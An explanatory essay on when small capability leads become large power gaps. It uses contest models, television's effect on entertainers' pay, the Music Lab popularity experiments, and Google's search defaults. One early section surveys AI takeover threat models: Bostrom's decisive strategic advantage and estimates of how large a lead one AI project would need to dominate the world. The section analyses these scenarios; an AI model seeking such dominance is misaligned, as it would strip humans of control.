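# When small capability leads become large power gaps, and when they do not

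## What capability leads and power gaps are, and what connects them

A slightly better competitor sometimes gains slightly more than a rival and sometimes takes everything. If a farm pays apple pickers by the box, a picker who fills 101 boxes earns 1% more than one who fills 100. An inventor who finishes a device a week before a rival and patents it can shut the rival out of the market, even if the two inventors are as close in skill as the pickers.

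Economists, military analysts and AI researchers have all studied how settings differ in turning performance into reward, mostly under different names. Three terms cover what their work has in common. A capability lead is how much better one actor performs than a rival on some measurable skill or technology. A power gap is how much more one actor than another controls what both want, such as money, territory, users or decisions. Amplification connects the two, and is calculated as the logarithm of the outcome ratio divided by the logarithm of the capability ratio. The power gap is proportional to the lead when amplification is 1 and larger than the lead when it is above 1. When amplification is 0, the lead makes no difference.

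### Two rivals at 101 and 100

The formula behind this definition comes from the economics of contests. Gordon Tullock used it to study rent-seeking, the effort that firms and lobbies spend on winning favours such as monopoly licences. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote it for two sides as

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^m$$

where each $C$ is what a side puts into the contest, each $p$ is what it gets out, and $m$ sets how sharply the outcome responds to the inputs. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing shows that $m$ is the amplification. The inputs in the original are resources such as money or troops, so putting a measured capability in their place stretches the formula a little.

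Now take two rivals who score 101 and 100 on some measure, a capability ratio of 1.01.

| How the reward depends on the scores | Better rival's share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to them | 50.2% | 1 |
| On their ratio raised to the 100th power | 73% | 100 |
| One exclusive prize goes to the best | 100% | No upper limit |
| Not at all, because both already solve every task | 50% | 0 |

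The proportional share is 101 divided by 201. The 73% comes from raising 1.01 to the 100th power, which gives about 2.70, so the better rival gets 2.70 parts out of every 3.70. The single prize is the extreme case. As Hirshleifer points out, when $m$ goes to infinity the curve becomes a step and the larger side wins with certainty, as in an auction where the highest bidder takes the whole prize. In the last row, the better rival still has a nominal lead but gains nothing from it.

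A $p$ of 73% can be either a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it. A firm left with 27% of a market still has a business, but an army with a 27% chance of victory will probably be destroyed. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) applies the same formula to fights in which the winner ends up with both sides' resources. Under that rule, one of our two rivals ends up with everything even if the exponent is 1 and their contest is very nearly a coin toss. A low exponent therefore means that being slightly better does little to decide who wins, but it doesn't rule out a huge power gap.

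The exponent is best treated as a crude measure, partly because it depends on the scale used to measure capability. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) borrows chess's Elo ratings to compare the war-making power of nations, and notes that a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. That holds anywhere on the scale, but the exponent changes. It is about 14 for a champion rated 2,800 against an opponent rated 2,400, and about 7 for a club player rated 1,500 against a beginner rated 1,100. Comparing exponents across different measures of skill therefore tells us very little.

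A power gap also doesn't imply a capability lead. Hirshleifer also worked out a version of the contest model in which success depends on the difference between the two inputs instead of their ratio. It suits contests with refuges, poor information and tired victors, where a side that commits nothing still keeps something. In one numerical example, both sides are equally effective, so neither has a capability lead, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort, the other does best by committing none, and the prize splits 93.3% to 6.7%, or about fourteen to one.

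### Conditions that enlarge a gap or hold it down

People who expect small leads to bring large rewards usually have one of four conditions in mind. An exclusive prize is a reward that only one competitor can hold, such as a patent, so a close second gets nothing. In direct conflict, each side can destroy the other's means of competing, so an early edge makes the next exchange more lopsided. Near-zero copying cost means that serving one more user, or running one more copy, costs almost nothing, so the best product can reach everyone without running out. A switching cost is the money, time or effort a user must spend to move to a rival product. It protects whichever competitor already has the users, even if a rival is better.

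Three other conditions tend to keep power gaps proportional to capability leads, or smaller. In a positive-sum setting, one side can gain without the other losing, so the weaker party can grow richer even as it falls behind. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who had it first to others, and through an economy. When diffusion is fast, others soon share the leader's advantage. A saturating advantage stops adding to the outcome once it reaches a sufficient level, as in the last row of the table.

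Real contests mix these conditions, which makes their outcomes hard to predict. Some older cases each come close to isolating one condition: entertainers' pay after television arrived, Google's rivalry with Bing, races to be first in science, a tank battle in 1991, the American nuclear lead after 1945, and the electrification of industry.

### One settlement or many rounds

Small leads can also grow large when a contest is repeated. Suppose our two rivals start with equal holdings and reinvest what they earn, and the better one's holdings grow by a factor 1% larger than the other's in every round. The effect of each round is no more than proportional to the lead, but after a hundred rounds the ratio between their holdings is 1.01 to the 100th power, the same 2.70 as before, and the better rival again holds 73% of the total.

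Both routes end in the same split, but they give the loser different chances to recover. A rival who loses a single decisive contest has no second chance. One who falls behind by 1% a round has a hundred rounds in which to copy the leader, find allies or change course, and the leader has to keep growing faster throughout. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research so that each gain speeds the next, would amplify a lead in this second way, by compounding.

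### How the question arose in AI

The best-known version of the question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether a single AI project might come to dictate the future. Bostrom calls the power this would take a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". This is the largest possible power gap. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group guide to the book, explains that a project gains this advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of other projects'. Faster progress at the critical stage would widen the lead, and how easily ideas spread also affects it. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and the worry is that AI might turn a lead of that ordinary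 size into complete control.

Grace's guide also distinguishes capability from control. All the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different parties ran the copies for their own ends. Grace considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a broader case against Bostrom's scenario in the same guide. He argued that new technologies typically spread through the whole world or, at the narrowest, through one country or wartime coalition. Unless its edge is enormous, a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity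 to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter, Diego Caleiro, objected that matching the world's armies, rather than its whole economy, might be enough. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

But Christiano allowed that the relative importance of different resources might change abruptly. If AI research capacity went from being a small part of the world's wealth to being most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, even if its lead over rivals had not grown. Christiano thought such a shock fairly unlikely, and expected it to do much less harm if people saw it coming.

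### Jumps in performance and jumps in impact

Much of the debate about AI has been about whether progress will come in jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It defines a discontinuity as one advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect, and measures its size by the number of years of past progress achieved at once. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts argued that a decisive strategic advantage probably requires a large discontinuity, and that discontinuities of more than about ten years are rare.

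On this account, easy copying does not create jumps in capability, though it can magnify a jump that has already happened for some other reason. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse and just as easy to copy.

Grace (2020) later reported on 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at once. Some of them hardly mattered. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of trend. It never filled its cargo holds, ran at a loss for years, and ended up laying telegraph cable. (The 400-year figure depends on how the trend is drawn. Grace used warship sizes as a stand-in, and their growth was accelerating. On a curve that reflects this, the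 ship was only 11 to 13 years early.) The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

A useful jump in capability may be a jump on only one measure. In 1858, the transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, which would have taken a week or more by ship. But a ship was still faster for messages longer than roughly 1,400 words.

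An AI's capability lead on an exam may be much smaller on the job, or absent. An AI may pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes in a set of slides on AI as a normal technology.

Steady improvement can also have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year after 1903, but their speed was no use for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they flew at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace finds the same pattern in the first intercontinental missiles, and adds that someone tracking the speeds of rockets and planes could have forecast the jump. A balance of power can shift suddenly in the same way, when steady improvement reaches a threshold such as the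 range needed to hit an enemy's capital or the reliability at which customers will trust a machine to work alone.

AI Impacts doubted that thresholds of this kind produce many jumps in things people care about. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend more and more to reach that speed, until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much and the buyer's value for money hardly changed. The group called the argument theoretical. It assumes that gunmakers see the threshold coming and have time to increase their spending until it offsets the gain. It also concerns value for money, which is a poor guide to power because the new gun is just as dangerous to an opposing army whatever its price.

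Smooth progress may also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still very steep. Building on this idea, Kokotajlo argued that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that several times in the past three centuries a country thirty years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. If AI makes history run ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of three years, or even about four months, should be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance of a single project gaining the ability to conquer the world at 30% or more, even if progress never jumps.

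Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, they speed up both the leader and the follower, and the lead in time shrinks as progress accelerates. Holding a three-year lead through such a period would be about as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought it could happen if research were concentrated enough, and guessed that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant work at the start would probably be enough.

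## Television and entertainers' pay: what happens when performance can be copied cheaply

Television lets a singer who would reach a few hundred people a night in a concert hall perform for everyone within range of the antenna, and each extra viewer costs the station almost nothing. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that technologies like television widen pay differences at the top of a profession, so that a performer who is slightly better than the next one can earn many times as much. Economists call these superstar effects.

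Rosen's model depends on two conditions. The first is that a worse performer is a poor substitute for a better one, just as watching two dull comedians doesn't make up for missing a funny one. The second is that one performance can reach many people at little extra cost.

### A market with two singers

Suppose 100,000 people in a city each want to hear one singer this evening. Each would pay up to $10.10 for the better of two singers and up to $10.00 for the other, so the capability ratio is again 1.01. If each singer can only perform in a hall with 500 seats, both halls sell out and both singers can charge the full amount. The better one takes $5,050 and the other $5,000, so pay is proportional to talent.

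Now suppose both singers can broadcast to the whole city at no cost to themselves. At equal prices everyone would choose the better singer. Even if the other cuts the price to zero, the better singer can keep the entire audience by charging just under ten cents. The better singer then earns about $10,000 and the other earns nothing. With a 2% lead, the better singer would earn about $20,000. Pay is therefore zero for anyone who isn't the best and rises steeply with further talent for the one who is, so the curve of pay against talent is convex, meaning that it bends upwards.

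The winner's audience has grown 200-fold, but the winner's pay has only about doubled. Most of the gain has gone to the listeners, who now hear the better singer for ten cents. In a city of 20,000 people, the winner would make only $2,000, which is less than the concert hall paid. So when copying is cheap, one performer can win the whole market without getting rich. To get rich, the performer also needs a very large market or must be clearly better than the runner-up.

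The concert-hall example removed cheap copying, and an example with two crossword setters in place of the singers removes the other ingredient. One setter writes 101 puzzles a year and the other writes 100 of the same quality. Digital copies cost nothing, and each of 100,000 keen solvers will pay ten cents for every puzzle they can get. Someone who has finished the first setter's puzzles still wants the second's, so every solver buys both sets. The setters make $1,010,000 and $1,000,000. Amplification is back to 1, even though copying is as cheap as it was for the singers.

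Real markets have many performers and many sizes of venue. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a standard version of Rosen's model to handle this, in which a theatre of size $s$ that hires a performer of talent $t$ earns

$$Y = \pi\,(s\,t)^{1/\phi}$$

where $\pi$ is the price of entertainment and $\phi$ measures how hard it is to operate at large scale. Because size and talent multiply each other, a good performer adds most in a big theatre, and competition between theatres puts the best performer in the biggest one. If theatre size rises with the $k$-th power of talent along this ranking, pay turns out to be proportional to $t^{(1+k)/\phi}$. Amplification is then $(1+k)/\phi$.

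With $k = 99$ and $\phi = 1$, a performer who is 1% better works in a theatre about 2.7 times as large and earns about 2.7 times as much. A technology that halves $\phi$ raises the pay ratio to about 7.3, with no change in anyone's talent. The model also predicts that as the stars serve more of the market, middling jobs disappear and some lower-ranked performers leave the profession.

### Local television in the United States

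Talent has no good numerical scale, so it is hard to check directly whether pay rises faster than talent. Koenig instead looked at how pay gaps changed. A new television antenna doesn't change local singers' talent, so if it widens the gaps in their pay, amplification has increased.

American television suited this test well because it began as a local business. From about 1941 to 1955, most stations filmed live near their own antennas, since pictures relayed from elsewhere were poor. Each launch therefore gave local entertainers a much larger audience. The Federal Communications Commission ranked places for stations by fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in show business couldn't make a station launch sooner. Koenig used census records to track actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets between 1940 and 1970.

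A four-year freeze on station licences made the test stronger. The Commission stopped all licensing in 1948 after finding an error in its model of how signals travel, which meant that neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. Places that had been next in line were left without a station for a reason unrelated to their entertainers. Top pay didn't rise in these places, though it should have if some other trend had been raising it in the kind of place that got television. Highly paid workers outside entertainment also saw no comparable rise where stations did open.

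Where a station did launch, the fraction of local entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all American earners rose by 4.1 percentage points, which nearly doubled it. According to the online appendix to Koenig's published article, the 99th percentile of local entertainers' pay rose by about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 35%. A rise of that size can carry many people over the top-1% threshold, so it is compatible with the near doubling. Income also became more concentrated within the profession. The top tenth of entertainers increased their share of its income by about 26%, the top hundredth by 57%, and the top thousandth by about 97%. These shares are less solid than the counts of high earners because the appendix estimates them by fitting a standard curve to the top of the pay distribution.

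Entertainers below the stars did worse. Employment in the profession fell by roughly 13%, with the heaviest losses in middle-income jobs, according to *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. In Koenig's December 2021 draft, the fall in employment covers every area that could receive a signal, including those with no local station, so a town could lose work for its musicians without gaining any television stars.

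The growth in the stars' audiences is less certain. Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people. Koenig's 2019 draft estimated that top entertainers' audiences grew nearly fourfold, while the February 2021 draft estimated nearly threefold. Either increase is far larger than the 20% rise in top pay. The February draft estimated that stars received about a fifth of the extra revenue from larger scale.

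Stars' pay depended on competition between employers. Top pay rose sharply where several stations competed for performers but barely moved where there was only one, including places where the freeze had blocked a second. The estimate of this difference is imprecise. The best performer is worth more to an employer when performances are cheap to copy, but a lone employer can keep most of that extra value.

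Koenig traced 59 of the leading television entertainers of 1949 back to their 1940 census records and found that they had already been unusually well paid before television. The stations had mostly hired existing stars, so television was not simply rewarding a different kind of person, such as people who looked good on camera.

After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, a show recorded in one place could air anywhere, so local filming was no longer necessary. By 1970 the pay differences between places with and without early stations had disappeared. The December draft describes Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on the Los Angeles station KTLA. Readers of a local television magazine had voted him the personality most deserving of national recognition. He tried for national fame but failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

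Pandit need not have become a worse organist. Being better than other local performers was valuable while viewers could see only local shows, but videotape let them watch performers from the rest of the country. A technology that makes someone a star in one city can end that person's career when it reaches further. Koenig's method can't measure how large the gaps became at the national stage, because once every place received the same recorded shows, there were no unaffected places left to compare.

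### Whether the best song wins

Rosen assumed that stars are better than their rivals, if only slightly. The economist Moshe Adler disagreed, and his *Stardom and Talent* (2005) describes the dispute. People enjoy having artists in common with their friends, so a performer who gets ahead by chance may stay ahead. The pay records from 1940 can't settle this, because the entertainers who were already well paid before television may also have got ahead by luck.

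One way to separate skill from luck would be to run history several times and see whether the same people win. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with songs. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Each participant took part in one of two successive experiments.

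In each experiment, the researchers put about a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world could see how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group to measure its quality, or at least its appeal to this audience.

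Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for $S$ songs with market shares $m_i$ that add up to 1 is

$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|$$

It is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in a song's market share between two worlds over all pairs of worlds, and then averaged the results over all the songs. A song with the same share in every world scores 0.

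The first experiment displayed the songs in a random order, with the download counts beside them. The second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that participants in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was then most downloaded, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

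Inequality rose accordingly. The Gini coefficients of the eight worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, where the independent group's was only 0.19. Copying a song was equally cheap for everyone, but people differed in how much they knew about each other's choices.

Success also became harder to predict. In both experiments, a song's share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the difference was not quite statistically significant ($p \approx 0.06$). The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

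So quality mattered, but mainly when the differences were large. On average across the eight worlds, more appealing songs did better, and near the top small differences in appeal went with larger differences in success, much as Rosen's model predicts. But Salganik and colleagues point out that this pattern came partly from people following one another, not just from tastes they already shared. In any single world, which of two closely matched songs did better probably depended a lot on who happened to download what early on. The market then amplified an early lead in popularity, and a small lead in quality was only one possible cause of that early lead.

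A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, used an online music market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

Luck may matter less when people sample more. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants. Those who could see download counts listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four, and success seemed to vary less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that people listened to enough songs that the appealing ones no longer went unnoticed. There were only two worlds, so this is weak evidence. Real music markets also have advertising, critics and friends who talk about bands, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger there.

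### Capacity, taste and adding up

Cheap copying usually has a limit. If each of the two singers' transmitters can serve only 40,000 of the city's 100,000 people, the singers can't serve everyone between them, so neither needs to undercut the other. They can charge full value and take $404,000 and $400,000. Amplification is 1 again, and both earn far more than the winner did when broadcasting had no limit. Surgeons face a much tighter limit because they can operate on only one patient at a time. An AI model can serve millions of users, but every answer takes some computing power.

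The example also assumed that everyone agrees on who the better singer is, but people's tastes in music differ, which leaves room for more than one winner. In Music Lab, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.98 if one song had taken every download, but it reached only 0.56 in the most unequal world of the first two experiments. Participants could download as many songs as they liked for free, which also helped the runners-up. A song that leads with one audience may not lead with another, even if it reaches both cheaply. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. With the older and more international participants, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Across all 48 songs, the correlation between the two audiences' independent preferences was only 0.37.

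Finally, superstar effects depend on the kind of work. Koenig told the American Economic Association that they don't arise where "two mediocre people can achieve just as much as one very good person". An employer can then hire the two mediocre people, so the very good one can't command more than their combined pay. A company with 10,000 invoices to type can replace one fast typist with two slow ones, but a theatre can't replace its best comedian with two mediocre ones. The same limit applies to AI workers if several copies of a weaker system can do the job of a stronger one.

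## Google and Bing: how switching costs and defaults protect a lead

Answering one more search costs a search engine very little, so the reasoning about two singers broadcasting to a whole city should apply. If everyone agreed that one engine was slightly better, everyone would use it. Google comes close to this, with 80% of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, according to court findings quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Microsoft's Bing, in second place, received 6%.

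But unlike listeners, who choose a singer anew each evening, many people never choose a search engine. They use the default, the one already set on their browser or phone. Google's share could therefore come from being better today or from having become the default first.

### Why an early lead can outlast the advantage that won it

In the basic model of switching costs, users stay with a product unless they think a rival is better by more than the switching cost.

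Suppose two companies sell accounting software, and their products score 101 and 100 for quality. New buyers have nothing to switch from, so they all choose the first company's product. Switching later would mean converting records and retraining staff, at a cost to each firm equivalent to five points of quality. If the second company then improves its product to 105 while the first stays at 101, nobody switches, even though every customer would choose the second if starting again. The worse product has the whole market, so amplification is below zero. The second company has to get past 106 to win any customers. If it had stayed at 100, the first could have let its product slip to 95 without losing a customer.

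New customers weaken this protection. If a tenth of the firms close each year and every firm that replaces them buys the better software, the first company's share falls to 59% after five years and below half after seven. But if new computers come with the first company's software already set up, new firms face the switching cost too, and the lead may never shrink. Being the default can therefore be worth a lot. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion under its default agreements, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

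Real users also have different tastes, may be wrong about a rival they have never tried, and may not think about the matter at all. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, built all of this into a model of the choice between Google and Bing. In slightly simplified notation, a user who is paying attention leaves the default if

$$(\tilde{q}_A - q_D) + t_i > \sigma(1-\delta)$$

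Here $q_D$ is the quality of the default engine, $\tilde{q}_A$ is what users believe about the quality of the alternative, and $t_i$ is the user's own taste for the alternative. On the right, $\sigma$ is the one-off cost of switching and $\delta$ is how much the user cares about the next fortnight relative to this one. Multiplying by $1-\delta$ spreads the cost over all future use. If $\delta$ is 0.99, a switching cost of two dollars is equivalent to only two cents a fortnight, so a small cost shouldn't stop anyone who clearly prefers the alternative from switching. Some fraction of users never consider switching and keep the default whatever its quality.

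### Paying Google users to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to find out which of these forces matter. In March and April 2024, they recruited American desktop and laptop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

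The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups:

- The control group read instructions about browser bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help with setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody asked them to choose again afterwards.
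- The switch bonus group, by far the largest, could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to make an active choice, with no money attached.

Requiring an active choice raised Bing's share of searches in that group only slightly, from 0.7% to 1.9%. These users had the settings page open and instructions for changing it, and nearly all of them still chose Google. The few Bing users in the study were more likely to switch. When they had to choose, 14% of them moved to Google, so inertia was protecting Bing's share as well as Google's.

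Experience of Bing made much more difference. In the $10 group, 58% of Google users took the money and switched. When the two weeks were up, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. In the last week of the study Bing's share was 22% across the paid groups, including everyone who had turned the offer down, compared with 2.5% in the active choice group. (These figures leave out people whose Bing results the researchers had altered, as described below.)

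Bing did better still in the default change group, where 81% accepted the offer. Its share there was 73% during the two paid days, then fell gradually and settled at about 40% after four weeks. When the researchers later asked a sample of those who had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

### Mistaken beliefs and inattention

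Allcott and colleagues fitted the model to these results and estimated a switching cost of 0.4 cents a fortnight, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their default. So on desktop computers, the trouble of changing a setting explains almost none of Google's lead. Inattention also explains little by itself, because most inattentive Google users would have picked Google anyway. The default's main effect is to stop people from finding out what Bing is like.

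There is good evidence that Google users had underestimated Bing. Using Bing for two weeks closed about a third of the gap in their ratings of the two engines' overall quality. Of those who actively chose to stay with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. The researchers also had the extension secretly reverse the order of Bing's results on each page for half of the $10 group. After using this version, people rated the relevance of its links only a little lower than they had rated the real Bing's before trying it.

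But 57% of those who stayed also said that they had got used to Bing, which is harder to describe as correcting a mistake. Having to get used to a new product is a cost of moving to it, so some of what looks like false belief may be a switching cost. Allcott and colleagues point out that both readings give nearly the same market shares in their model. The difference would matter more to a rival deciding what to do, because good reviews might correct a mistaken belief, but people only get used to a product by using it.

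Beliefs have such a large effect because many people are nearly indifferent between the two engines. Offering $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%, about 29 points more than an active choice did. Raising the payment to $10 added another 33 points, and raising it to $25 added only 10 more. (The $1 and $25 groups had fewer than a hundred people each, so these increases are rough estimates.) In the model, experience makes Bing worth only 21 cents more every two weeks to Chrome users, but that is enough to make many of the nearly indifferent ones choose Bing. A small difference in perceived quality can therefore move many users at first, but very few once only those who strongly prefer Google are left.

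### How much of the lead is quality

Allcott and colleagues then adjusted the mix of browsers to match American desktop users and used the model to estimate what would happen under different conditions.

| Scenario | Google | Bing | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 88.9% | 11.1% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | 10.9% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows both engines' true quality | 79.7% | 20.3% | $0.32 |
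| Both of these, so no frictions | 75.8% | 24.2% | $5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | 12.4% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | 25.9% | $0.06 |

Removing every friction more than doubles Bing's share, but Google keeps three quarters of the market. Google's share falls from about eight times Bing's to about three times. We don't know the ratio of the two engines' quality, but this change cuts amplification by about 45% whatever that ratio is.

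The frictions also reinforce each other. Having users actively choose a search engine slightly raises Google's share, and correcting their beliefs about Bing lowers it by 9 points, but doing both lowers it by 13. Many users stay with Google both because they never think about the default and because they have a low opinion of Bing, so removing one reason leaves the other.

Google's being a better search engine today explains only part of the remaining 76%. That figure also includes differences in taste, and some of Google's quality may itself be a product of its past share. Still, the preference for Google is real and sometimes strong. Making Bing the default everywhere would split the market evenly, but it would cost about $73 per user per year, because many inattentive people would be stuck with an engine they like much less.

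Experience in Europe fits the estimate for choice screens. Google had to introduce one on new Android devices after a 2018 European Commission ruling, and the researchers' summary in ProMarket reports that such screens reduced its market share by less than two percentage points.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns phones. Allcott and colleagues couldn't run parts of their experiment on mobile devices, where they think switching costs may be higher. Their participants were also younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

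*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, sets out an experiment with fifteen conditions across iPhones and desktop computers. One group of iPhone users must pick a default from a ballot of five search engines. Another sees the same ballot with Google listed last, and a third sees it without Google. A further group runs a small program that automatically makes DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused rival, the default. Allcott and colleagues' participants had to change the setting by hand. Kandula and colleagues ask about perceived quality, then check back after a delay to ask again and see which changes have lasted.

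Data collection is still under way, so the paper describes only the design and can't yet confirm or contradict the desktop results. The most important comparison will be between the full ballot and the ballot without Google. If iPhone users mostly pick Google from the full ballot, but many of those who aren't offered it keep the alternative they picked, inexperience and inattention probably matter on phones too. If the full ballot alone moves many people, switching costs or inattention must be holding back more users who already prefer a rival on phones than on desktops.

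### From users to data to quality

A lead in users might also help a search engine attract more users. In the US government's case against Google, the trial court described a loop in which each search records what someone wanted and which link they clicked. An engine with more of these records can give better results, which attract more users, whose searches bring in more data and more advertising revenue. Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

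That enormous advantage in data need not make the search results much better. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate how much the data help. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches for each term accumulated. The people searching for a term can change over time, and someone who looks up a news story late may only want to check a date and not click at all. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicking that they could trace to changes in the top-ranked link.

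The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of searches added about the same amount. Going from 300 searches to 1,900 added about 1.5 percentage points. On this estimate, giving Bing all of Google's click and query data would raise its click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

Better results also seem to win over few users. Reversing the order of Bing's links cut clicks on the top result by 15 percentage points, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points. That estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. When Allcott and colleagues included both steps of the loop in their model, the effects of the policies in the table grew by only about 1%. In the model, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's share at 88.9%.

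Allcott and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work. It relies on new search terms and leaves out other benefits of scale, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches. It also concerns Bing, which already has plenty of data. When returns are logarithmic, the benefit depends on the factor by which the data grow. Google's data would give Bing about nine times as much data as it has now, but could give a newcomer many thousands of times as much, and so help the newcomer much more. This fits the court's finding that even a little extra data can noticeably improve a small search engine.

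The loop also works through money, where the case for a strong effect looks better. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in the appeal, explains why an entrant can't expect to outbid Google for default status. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from a market, but it and an entrant would earn $35 million each if they shared it. The monopolist would pay up to $65 million to keep the entrant out, but the entrant would pay at most $35 million to get in. The monopolist has this advantage whenever competition would reduce the two firms' total profits, even if its product isn't better. An entrant good enough to enlarge the market might still win the bidding.

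Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, closed within four years of launching, even though it had raised money, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. The court attributed the closure partly to Neeva's lack of access to the best ways of reaching users.

### What the courts have decided

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. About half of all American queries went through defaults covered by Google's exclusive agreements. Mehta found that these agreements had deprived rivals of the users and data they needed to compete. Google's payments to Apple, which were $20 billion in 2022, had also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine. Mehta accepted that the agreements were not the only reason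 for Google's dominance, but found that they had contributed to it significantly.

In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive default agreements. Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of part of its search index and some of its data on users' searches, and must supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify. According to Fortune (2025), the remedies last six years, and a technical committee will help enforce them.

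Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban it from paying for default status. Distributors must be free to change their defaults each year, but Google can still offer them the most money. Mehta acknowledged that allowing the payments might leave the market resistant to change, but worried that a ban would hurt the browser companies and phone makers that depend on them.

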